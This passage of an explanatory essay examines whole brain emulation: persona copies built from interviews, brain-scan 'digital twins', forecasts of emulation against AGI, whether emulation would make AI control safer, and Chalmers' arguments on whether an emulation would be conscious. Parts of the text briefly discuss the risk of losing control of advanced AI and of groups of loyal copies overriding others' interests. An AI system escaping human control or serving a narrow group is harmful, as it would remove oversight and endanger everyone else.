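Nobody knows how small the network could get, or what would be lost in shrinking it. It would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and like the model trained on a diary, it might produce false memories of things its training didn't cover. That might not matter to an employer, but it probably would to a person hoping to live on as software. An employer who only wants the work done also has little reason to start with a human brain, because much of its capacity goes to running a body and it didn't evolve to run cheaply on chips.

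### Imitating people from interviews and surveys

Developers can already make a much cheaper kind of copy by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, and they also completed surveys and experiments. The models then predicted answers they had not seen to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. In results updated in November 2026, accuracy depended on what the model had to work with:

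| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model given basic demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Researchers often divide a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports a score of 85 percent on this measure for an earlier version of the study. In the updated results, the copies made from interviews and surveys score about 92 percent. Copies made only from demographic facts score 76 percent, so much of a high score may come from knowing what sort of person is answering. The richer copies also predicted personality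 traits better, but they were no better at predicting choices in economic games played for real money.

A harder test gave much worse results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made copies of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the same people, asking, for example, whether they would share a news article or apply for a job, and compared the copies' answers with the people's on 164 measures. An answer scored 100 percent if it matched exactly and lost more points the further off it was.

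| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75 percent is easy to get. If people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 were spread evenly, a program that always answered 4 would score 71 percent. Correlation is a better measure because it shows how well the copies' answers match the differences between people. A correlation of 0.20 means they account for about 4 percent of those differences. Adding the 500 answers raised the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy compared with using demographic facts alone.

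The two studies used different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. The General Social Survey asks about opinions and circumstances that a long interview is likely to touch on, while Peng and colleagues presented people with situations they had not discussed. Employees constantly face new situations, so the second test is closer to what a digital worker would need to pass. Both teams also found that the copies behaved too rationally, and extra information about the person did not correct this in Park and colleagues' economic games.

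These copies cost almost nothing compared with an emulation. Five hundred answers come to about 128,000 characters, which a leading model can read for less than a dollar. According to Peng and colleagues, a company called Simile, which grew out of the interview study, has raised \$100 million, but its product replaces survey respondents rather than workers. If a law firm copied its best lawyer this way, the language model would supply the legal skill and the interview would supply the lawyer's opinions, so the firm could get most of the benefit from the model alone.

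### Imitating people from brain scans

Brain scans might capture things that people can't put into words. In November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

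The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans ten rounds of experiments, according to its *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. They do this in a powerful MRI scanner, which shows where the brain is active, and again wearing sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, which show when it is active. The institute wants a model that can predict brain activity and help doctors choose treatments for individual patients, but it has not promised to copy a person.

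The recordings would not be detailed enough for that anyway. They average about 140 hours per person. MRI is far too coarse to show synapses. It also measures blood flow, which responds so slowly that a single image can reflect more than 20 spoken words. The magnetic sensors are much faster but blurrier. A model trained on such data might learn how brains in general respond to a film or a question, and perhaps how one volunteer's responses differ from another's.

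Other "digital twins" of the brain are coarser still. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes nearly 7,000 twins made from brain scans of people in 16 countries. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions of roughly a billion neurons each, and the researchers adjusted its settings until it produced scans like the person's. The fitted settings differed between healthy people and people with dementia, which could help researchers choose treatments to test. The team does not yet know whether a twin can predict how the person's brain will change over time.

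## Whether AI will come first, and whether emulation would be a safer route

Hanson's em economy works only if emulations arrive well before AI can do the same jobs, since employers with cheap AI would have little reason to copy people. The order also matters for safety. Some people who fear losing control of advanced AI have hoped that emulated humans would come first and help manage it.

### Why emulation once looked likely to come first

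Copying a brain may not require the understanding of how thinking works that programming a mind from scratch does. Hanson relied on this difference in *The Age of Em*, where he expects emulations within about a century and other human-level AI much later. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialisms had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Most said 5 to 10 percent of the way, and saw no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

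AI progress has since sped up. Developers found that they could train large neural networks to do many kinds of mental work without understanding how people do it. This gave AI the advantage that Hanson had credited to emulation.

Early forecasts of emulation depended heavily on the price of computers. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom projected when \$1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. If supercomputers kept improving at their recent rate, that would happen in 2019 for a network of spiking neurons and in 2033 for a model with ion channels. If ordinary computers were the better guide, the dates were 2042 and 2068. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model with ion channels was detailed enough.

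The 2019 date was much too early. In 2026, that much arithmetic still takes about 15,000 H100 chips, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where "50 percent by 2064" comes from

A much-quoted forecast gives a 50 percent chance of human emulation by 2064, assuming emulation is ever achieved. It comes from a working paper by Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly credits it to the 2008 roadmap.

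Sandberg assumed that emulation needs affordable hardware, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The date of arrival is therefore the latest of three dates:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

He had a computer draw these dates at random 100,000 times. In each run, serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years and typically took about a decade. The neuroscience was far less predictable, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The hardware date depended on how much detail the emulation needed, on a budget between \$1 million and \$1 billion, and on how far the price of computing fell before levelling off.

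Sandberg's earlier versions used a different set of historical computer prices, which changed the results considerably:

| | Earlier price data | Later price data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation ever arrives | 2059 | 2064 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2047–2074 | 2053–2080 |
| Chance before 2040, if it ever arrives | 10% | 2.4% |
| Runs in which computers never become good enough | 51% | 20% |

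Computers become good enough in 80 percent of the runs, and half of those runs reach emulation by 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40 percent across all runs. With the earlier data, the chance by 2059 is about 25 percent.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson called the assumption behind these failures, that computing would soon stop getting cheaper forever, "crazy implausible", and added that the model doesn't allow for growing budgets. Sandberg warned that the results largely reflected his own guesses. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of runs and neuroscience in 35 percent, but the shortage of biological data now looks like the bigger obstacle. The model also leaves out AI that could do the research.

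### Dates for worms, mice and people

Confident predictions have a poor record in this field. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that news of Markram's 2009 forecast, which proved wrong, spread widely. Later that year he wrote an angry letter to IBM after a rival there announced a simulation of a cat's brain.

Recent forecasts for a human brain differ by most of a century:

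| Forecast | Worm | Fly or young fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median date from their 2024 survey | 2045 | Not asked | 2065 | 2125 |
| The same survey, median dates for 10% and 90% confidence | 2035 and 2055 | Not asked | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |
| Schons, writing in 2026 | No date | In 3 to 8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Schons calls his dates for mouse and human emulations optimistic, and they assume that someone first succeeds with a smaller brain. He allows up to ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push a human emulation into the 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals. The neuroscientists were asked about an emulation that behaves just like the particular brain it copies, which is harder to achieve and may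 explain part of the gap between their estimates and his.

Schons's date for a mouse emulation, the 2030s, is in some tension with his own guide, where he says that scientists may not be able to record a mouse's whole brain until late this century, if ever. To emulate a mouse in the 2030s, researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach he considers speculative. Early emulation is more plausible for small brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most and could happen within the decade.

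Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, from 2023, gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, down from 2060 a year earlier.

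In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience, including both emulations and conscious AI. Eighty-nine percent thought such systems were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The experts considered brain simulations the most likely kind to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first conscious systems to be AI built with machine learning. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, which makes their doubts about an early arrival more convincing.

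*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*, an explainer, likewise reports that researchers tend to expect AGI to arrive by another route. The 2026 memo that estimated an emulation's running costs, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, says the two sets of forecasts hardly overlap. That slightly overstates the gap, since the AI researchers' forecast of 2047 falls in the same decade as Schons's date for a human emulation. But emulation would come first only if the slower forecasts for AI and the most optimistic ones for neuroscience both proved right, and AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey.

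### AI agents as a digital workforce

Employers can already copy software that does some of the work Hanson expected from ems. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

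Agents can also work together in large numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, though a rival mathematician disputes the credit for the method. The agents' work totalled 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

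Nobody could do this with emulations on today's computers. At 20,000 H100s each, 10,000 emulations would need 200 million H100s. The memo estimates the world's entire stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else.

Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI now completes two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. That share is not a measure of overall human ability, and Fable still fails at most of the projects. Even so, his assumption looks very unlikely to hold for another few decades.

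AI agents cannot replace emulations for every purpose. A woman would need a copy of herself to find out what ten years of meditation would do to her, and so would someone who hopes to survive as software. But Karnofsky's predictions about productivity mostly depend on capable workers that can be copied, whether they are AI agents or emulations.

### Digital people after AGI

Karnofsky's hope on Cold Takes for digital people within decades depends on advanced AI speeding up the research, so his argument does not require emulation to come first. In that case, AI would start the transformation, and digital people would be one of its results.

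Schons doubts that AI would help as much as this suggests. Emulation depends on dozens of steps that have to happen in order, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. If half of a 20-year programme is physical work, the programme would still take ten years even if AI finished the other half instantly.

The memo is more optimistic, because a very rich project could do much of the physical work in parallel. It assumes superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, which makes software and data analysis almost free. Three slow steps remain:

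| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct its wiring | 2–4 months |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the best case and more than a year as realistic. Even superintelligent AI would have to wait one to three months for neurons grown in a dish to mature before it could experiment on them. It would probably need at least two batches, one to find the rules and another to check them. Better simulations of molecules might replace some experiments, but someone would still have to check the simulations against real cells.

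It is also unknown whether an emulation would need closer to a million experiments or 100 million. In each one, researchers would stimulate a neuron in a known way, wait, then kill it to read its chemical state, so they would see the neuron at only one later moment. The memo estimates that a million experiments would cost about \$100 million, and that 100 million experiments would cost between \$5 billion and \$10 billion.

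The human scan may be the weakest part of the schedule. Scanning a brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, and scanning one in three months would take about 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the microscopes while biologists worked on the neurons, which would require production to expand enormously within months.

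Testing could also take longer than planned. A mouse emulation might behave normally for a week but drift badly over a year. Simulating a year at five times normal speed would take ten weeks, and any serious mistake would mean starting again. Emulation therefore seems more likely to arrive a few years after superintelligent AI than one year after. If AGI only matched human researchers, the delay would probably be longer.

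That is still soon enough for Karnofsky's larger point to hold. People who wanted to avoid death might pay for emulation long after it had stopped making sense as a source of labour. But they would join an economy that AI had already transformed, and whoever controlled the AI might have set many of the rules they would live under.

### Whether an emulation would have human values

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. Emulation seems to offer a shortcut because a faithful copy of a decent person would already care about other people, for the same reasons as the original, whereas a language model can describe kindness accurately without being kind.

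Schons writes in his essay that he took up brain emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the risks of advanced AI, though the speed of AI development has since made him less sure that it would. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) treats emulation as a possible form of human-aligned software intelligence. Sandberg gave a talk at the workshop called "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

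The shortcut works only if the emulation accurately reproduces the person's character. Small errors in modelling how synapses change might affect an emulation the way a drug affects a person, and the memo warns that the result could be "effectively drunk or insane". Making an emulation much more intelligent would be riskier still, because it would mean changing the brain far more drastically than any drug does.

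A perfect copy might also change when it woke to find that it had no body, that its original was dead, and that other people could pause or duplicate it. The memo argues that AI may be easier to trust, since developers can inspect its internal workings and will have put far more effort into testing it. Engineers could record everything inside an emulation too, but might not understand the recordings. On the other hand, a person's friends and colleagues may have watched that person make difficult choices for decades, longer than anyone has known an AI system. But the person made those choices without being able to copy themselves.

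A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values and use the findings to train AI. The memo argues that this is unnecessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about values from human writing, and researchers can interview people, which, unlike brain scanning, doesn't kill them. This is a good reply if the difficulty is finding out what people value, but it is less convincing if the difficulty is getting AI to act on those values, since an emulation would show how a brain turns values into decisions. However, one person's brain might be a poor guide to everyone else's values, and scanning many would require many volunteers willing to die.

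### Copying trusted people in a crisis

Suppose a government has a few months to decide whether a new AI system is safe, and trusts only a handful of experts to judge. It might make hundreds of digital copies of the best expert and run them faster than human speed. The copies would share that person's knowledge and loyalties, so the government would not need to vet each one separately.

Computing power would limit the size of this team. By the memo's estimate, one percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 100 people. A government could hire 100 people for far less, so emulation would help only if the government needed copies of one particular person.

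Emulations may also be too slow to let humans keep up with AI. During the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes, an emulated mathematician running at five times human speed would have had 440 hours, or about 18 days, which is hardly enough to check what 10,000 agents were doing. Better computers might let emulations run faster, but they would also speed up the AI.

### Who would control the copies

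Copies of one person could cooperate unusually well. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might solve problems of trust that governments can't solve today. For example, rival countries might agree to let copies of the same inspector monitor both sides. But a group loyal to one ruler, or simply to itself, could override everyone else's interests.

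How suddenly emulations arrived would affect this danger. In Sandberg's model, if hardware is the last requirement, the first emulations are expensive and emulations of smaller animals give people plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap when the breakthrough happens. In some of those runs, \$1 million could immediately pay for billions of emulations. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases. Memory is far too expensive for that today, but it would be more plausible after decades of progress in computing.

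In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought emulation would be much more destabilising if computer security were so weak that thieves could easily steal computing time or copies of people. An emulation built after AGI would lose the benefit of slow hardware, and its safety might depend on whether AI was better at protecting computers or at breaking into them.

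### Whether brain research would speed up dangerous AI

Before researchers can emulate a complete human brain, they will probably learn how some types of neuron change with experience, or how one region of the brain learns from a few examples. AI developers could use these discoveries immediately, without copying anyone's character. Partial success would therefore strengthen AI without giving it the human values that were supposed to make emulation safe.

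Filling gaps in the data with machine learning would make this worse. If engineers did not know how a group of neurons learned, they could train an artificial network to do the same job. The resulting mind might resemble the original person for half a minute, then diverge as its inhuman learning rules took effect. It might still be very capable. It is much easier to train a system to be useful than to show that it learns and changes as a particular person would.

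A secret project might keep partial results from AI companies until it had a complete emulation. But emulation requires many kinds of specialists and probably years of work, and a project without outside experts would be less likely to succeed. It would also have to stop everyone who left from using what they had learned.

Mapping the brain's wiring is less worrying than discovering its learning rules, because a wiring map does not by itself explain how a brain learns and so probably helps AI developers less. However, learning rules are also among the things emulation most needs. Researchers who only made maps would avoid most of the danger, but they would lack what a digital person needs to form new memories.

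AI's progress has weakened this objection but not removed it. Developers have built today's systems with little help from detailed brain data, and the memo estimates that \$100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That figure is an average, though, and a single discovery about how brains learn from so little data might have a much larger effect. It would be hard to predict which project would make that discovery.

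### Whether emulation first would reduce the total risk

Even if emulations were safer than AI, someone would probably still build advanced AI later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations might make the second transition safer, but that benefit would have to outweigh the danger of the first.

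Let $a$ be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, $c$ the risk from introducing emulations, and $b$ the remaining risk from AI once emulations are there to help. Emulation first is safer only if

$$(1-c)(1-b) > 1-a.$$

If developing AI first carries a 20 percent risk and having emulations beforehand would halve it, the emulation-first route is safer only if introducing emulations carries a risk below about 11 percent. If emulations would reduce the AI risk only to 15 percent, the limit is about 6 percent. Bostrom concluded that the emulation-first route should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI. He also worried that emulation research would produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, which he thought might be especially dangerous.

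That calculation assumes a funder can choose which technology comes first, but a funder can only make one order slightly more likely. Suppose emulation first would lower the total risk by five percentage points, and each extra year of preparation for AGI would lower it by one. Bringing AGI forward by a day would add about 0.003 points to the risk. To offset that, spending \$100 million would need to have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of changing the order. The forecasts overlap so little that even a chance that small is doubtful.

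The chance would be better under a global moratorium on advanced AI, which might give emulation time to catch up. The memo considers this the best case for funding the research now. It imagines a moratorium that begins once AI is advanced enough to help with emulation, which then takes $T$ months to build. If earlier funding shortens this by $\Delta$ months, it matters only if the moratorium collapses during the time saved. For a moratorium with a constant chance of collapse each month, the probability of this is at most about

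$$0.37\,\frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

The memo estimates that \$100 million would save only 0.3 months out of 12, because AI would redo most of the work better. The chance of making a difference is therefore at most 0.9 percent, and the memo uses 0.3 percent as more reasonable. It then assumes a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and governments agree to a moratorium, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

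The memo concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, reducing its probability by three in a million would save about 25,000 lives in expectation, at roughly \$4,000 each, which is similar to the cost per life saved by good global health charities. The investment looks poor mainly in comparison with other work on AI risk, and the estimate would change tenfold if any one of the guesses were wrong by a factor of ten.

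A much larger grant might achieve little more, because a field of fewer than 500 people would need years to train staff and build laboratories before it could spend a billion dollars well. According to the memo, such spending would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

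## The case that an emulated person would be conscious

An emulation that could suffer would matter even if it had no economic use. In his FAQ on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a digital copy of a person putting a hand on a virtual stove. The software sends the copy the same signals a real burn would, and the copy cries "Ow!" and jerks its hand away, as any accurate emulation would. Karnofsky believes the copy would also feel pain, for the same reasons a human does.

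Philosophers often explain consciousness by saying that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. Having a headache feels like something, for example, while being a stone presumably does not. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 article *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter". If we knew everything about how a system works, we could tell whether it was intelligent, but seemingly not whether it had experiences.

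### Functionalism

The main reason to expect an emulation to be conscious is functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems have the same experiences if they share the same functional organisation, in enough detail to fix how they would behave. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs from outside. Sandberg and Bostrom define a perfect emulation as one whose states change by the same rule as the brain's, so it would share the brain's functional organisation.

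Computer models reproduce only some properties of what they model. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. Functionalists think consciousness also depends only on organisation, while opponents who hold a biological view think that simulating consciousness, like simulating wetness, does not produce it.

Nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, but Chalmers replies that nobody can explain how neurons do it either, so the default assumption should be that both can. The case for neurons is somewhat stronger because everyone knows of at least one conscious brain but of no conscious chip.

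Intuition doesn't settle whether an emulated person would be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle play the part of a brain's neurons, and he found it bizarre that this would create a group mind. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre for 100 billion neurons to create a mind, yet they do. He therefore looked for an argument that does not depend on which materials seem capable of experience.

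### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Suppose surgeons can replace a neuron with an electronic device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The gradual replacement argument then has six steps:

1. Replacing one neuron makes no difference to the rest of the brain, so the patient talks and acts as before.
2. Surgeons can repeat the operation until the whole brain is electronic, and the patient will still talk and act as before.
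3. If the patient has no experiences at the end, they either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. A single replacement could not plausibly end all experience.
5. Experience could not plausibly fade away without the patient noticing.
6. The patient is therefore still conscious at the end.

Chalmers defends the fourth step by asking what would happen if one neuron did make all the difference. Surgeons could turn a person's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. They could also replace it a few molecules at a time, so a few molecules would have to make all the difference. He notes that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps of this kind.

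His defence of the fifth step is the "fading qualia" argument, which also appears in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose qualia have faded because half his brain has been replaced with silicon. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. Joe is conscious, rational and in good mental health, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's qualia would not have faded.

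Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade too. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but their illness has also damaged the way they form beliefs, and Joe has no such damage. John Searle imagined a patient who notices his experience fading and listens in horror as his own voice reports colours he can no longer see. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the horror, since every part is working as it did before.

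### Dancing qualia

Even if fading is impossible, an electronic brain might have different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers designed a second argument, "dancing qualia", to rule this out.

Chalmers imagines a series of brains between the original, which sees an apple as red, and a silicon copy that supposedly sees it as blue. The first has 10 percent of its neurons replaced, the next 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue, so two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences, although only a tenth of their material differs. Surgeons could take the patient who still has neurons in that tenth, install the silicon version as a backup, and add a switch that puts either circuit in control. Each flip would change how the apple looks to the patient, from red to blue or back. But both circuits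 affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the patient would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading experience, because the patient could be staring at the apple when its colour changed.

Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. A person might not notice a very slight change of shade, so the argument does not rule one out. Surgeons also cannot connect a circuit to a brain that runs at a different speed, so the argument leaves open whether speed affects experience. Chalmers thinks such an effect would be arbitrary, but the gap still matters for digital people, who might run much faster than humans.

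Moravec's imagined patient has a similar switch, a button for comparing brain tissue with the program that will replace it. Chalmers predicts that anyone who tried such a switch would report that red looked the same throughout, and would become more convinced that organisation determines experience. But the patient would give the same report even if the colour had changed, because both circuits send the same signals to the mouth. By Bayes' rule, a report that is equally likely either way is no evidence. The argument therefore rests on how implausible it is that the colour could change without the patient noticing, which no operation could test.

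### Why Chalmers is not a physicalist

Chalmers doubts the physicalist view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who lives in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. She still does not know what it is like to see red, so the physical facts seem to leave something out.

Chalmers thinks experience could be an additional feature of the world that laws of nature connect to physical systems. In a universe with different laws, a perfect physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing. The replacement arguments are about the laws of this universe, and he concludes that those laws connect experience to organisation rather than to any particular material. This position, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, implies that an emulation would be conscious even if its experiences were something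 more than its computations.

### Whether a device could replace a neuron

Besides firing spikes, a device surrounded by living cells would have to release neuropeptides, pass current to its neighbours, and grow or lose synapses as the patient learned. The job would get easier as the operation went on, because neighbouring devices could exchange signals electronically, and only those still touching living tissue would have to handle chemicals.

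Some sceptics doubt that any computer could reproduce what a neuron does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, and adds that even if the sceptics were right, this would not refute his principle, which applies only to systems with the same organisation. But the principle would then be useless to anyone who hoped to be uploaded. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons, glia and similar cells can support the organisation that consciousness requires. The replacement argument therefore shows, at most, that a machine would be conscious if it matched a brain closely enough, and not that such a machine is possible.

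No real emulation would match the original person perfectly, and errors in its learning rules might build up until it no longer behaved like them. It could still be conscious, as people are when they are drunk or have lost their memories. If functionalism is true, an emulation could be a very poor copy of someone and still feel pain, which is a reason to worry about failed early attempts.

It is harder to judge whether cheaper substitutes for emulation would be conscious. A small network trained to imitate an emulation, or a language model that has read an interview with the person, might give the person's answers through completely different internal steps. The replacement argument does not apply to either, so it is least useful for judging the digital workers that would cost the least to run.

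### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

Karnofsky argues that if his thoughts became less vivid during the operation, he would notice and might say so. Since the devices keep his behaviour exactly as it was, he would not say so, and he concludes from this that he would not have noticed anything. But the devices would keep him from mentioning a loss even if he had suffered one. He also needs the claim that a healthy, rational person cannot be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers defends that claim as very plausible, but accepts that the alternative may not be contradictory.

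Critics ask why anyone should trust Joe's reports. The argument is supposed to persuade people who doubt that a fully electronic patient is conscious, even though that patient would insist on it. These doubters already think that such reports can be false, so they need a reason to believe the same reports from a half-electronic patient. Every person whose reports have seemed trustworthy so far had a biological brain.

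Chalmers answers that Joe reasons as well as anyone. This is true in the sense that Joe's reasoning has the right organisation, but the two sides disagree about whether that organisation is enough to keep him in touch with his experiences.

Doubting Joe, however, could mean doubting everyone else too. Living brains constantly undergo small physical changes that don't affect how they work. If such changes can alter experience, Chalmers argues, everyone's qualia might be shifting all the time without anyone noticing. A biological theorist can reply that the body replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, whereas the surgeons replace cells with silicon. The theorist then has to explain which differences in material matter, and why.

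A critic might also deny that Joe's experience would be a faint version of a normal one, since seeing pale pink is a complete experience of a different colour. If consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does, Joe might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and it would be hard to say what he was wrong about. This helps the critic only if patients become borderline cases before losing much of their experience, because otherwise some of them would be clearly conscious and clearly mistaken. But such a rapid change from rich experience to a borderline state looks a lot like the sudden disappearance that Chalmers finds incredible.

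Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the dancing version depends on using an expression in two senses. The word "notice" can be read in two ways. If noticing a change means forming a new judgement about it, the patient cannot notice, because the switch leaves all judgements as they were. If it means that things start to look different, then on the sceptic's view the patient does notice. An experience that changes without any change in judgement would be very odd, but not necessarily impossible.

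### From an electronic brain to a program

Karnofsky's last step is to take the finished network out of the skull and connect it to artificial inputs and outputs. The network would still consist of billions of separate devices, each acting directly on its neighbours. In an emulation on today's computers, by contrast, each chip would handle millions of neurons, and each neuron would exist only as numbers in memory that the chip kept updating.

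Chalmers extends the argument to this case by imagining that surgeons replace each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. One of these people could then take over a second neuron's job by keeping written notes on the state of both neurons. If they kept combining jobs, a single clerk would eventually do them all from an enormous stack of notes. Chalmers argues that if experience survives each merger, it survives the last one. He accepts that this system of marks on paper would have experiences, though they would not be the clerk's. An ordinary computer does essentially the same work as the clerk, but much faster.

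Many people reject the argument because they find it too implausible that a system of paperwork could have a mind. A more specific objection is that neurons act on one another directly, whereas one note affects another only because the clerk reads it and follows the rules. Chalmers thinks the system can still have the same causal organisation as the brain. Others disagree, including supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware.

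The choice of hardware might therefore matter. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey considered brain-like chips especially promising because they could more clearly replicate the brain's functions, whereas other computers arguably only simulate them. An emulation on chips with a separate circuit for each neuron would avoid most of the objection about the clerk, though such chips might cost more to build.

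### What the copy would say about itself

Karnofsky also imagines asking his digital copy whether it is conscious. It insists that it is, as he would. He then proves to the copy that it is running on a computer, and it still insists that it is conscious, as he would if someone proved the same thing to him. The copy reasons exactly as he does and has access to the same facts, so he asks what rational basis he could have for thinking it is wrong.

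A sceptic can answer that Karnofsky has his own experience as evidence, which the copy lacks if it has no experience. Assuming that the two have the same evidence therefore amounts to assuming that the copy is conscious. Chalmers finds Joe implausible because Joe is conscious and yet mistaken. He is more willing to accept that a completely unconscious system could make false claims, since "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". This makes the replacement argument stronger than the argument from the copy's testimony.

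Karnofsky's argument about causes is more persuasive. He thinks that consciousness, whatever it is, must be what leads people to say they are conscious. People say so because of how their brains process information, and the copy would process information in the same way. A sceptic could reply that experience has no effect on what people say, but then it is a mystery why their reports of experience are ever true. Or the sceptic could say that experience causes the reports in people and something else causes them in the copy. That is coherent, but it requires neurons to contribute something that a perfect working substitute would not.

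The point about causes also makes an emulation's claim to be conscious better evidence than a chatbot's. A chatbot may make that claim because it has learned from the writing of people who make it, whereas an emulation would do so because it reproduced the process that leads people to make the claim.

### What philosophers and researchers believe

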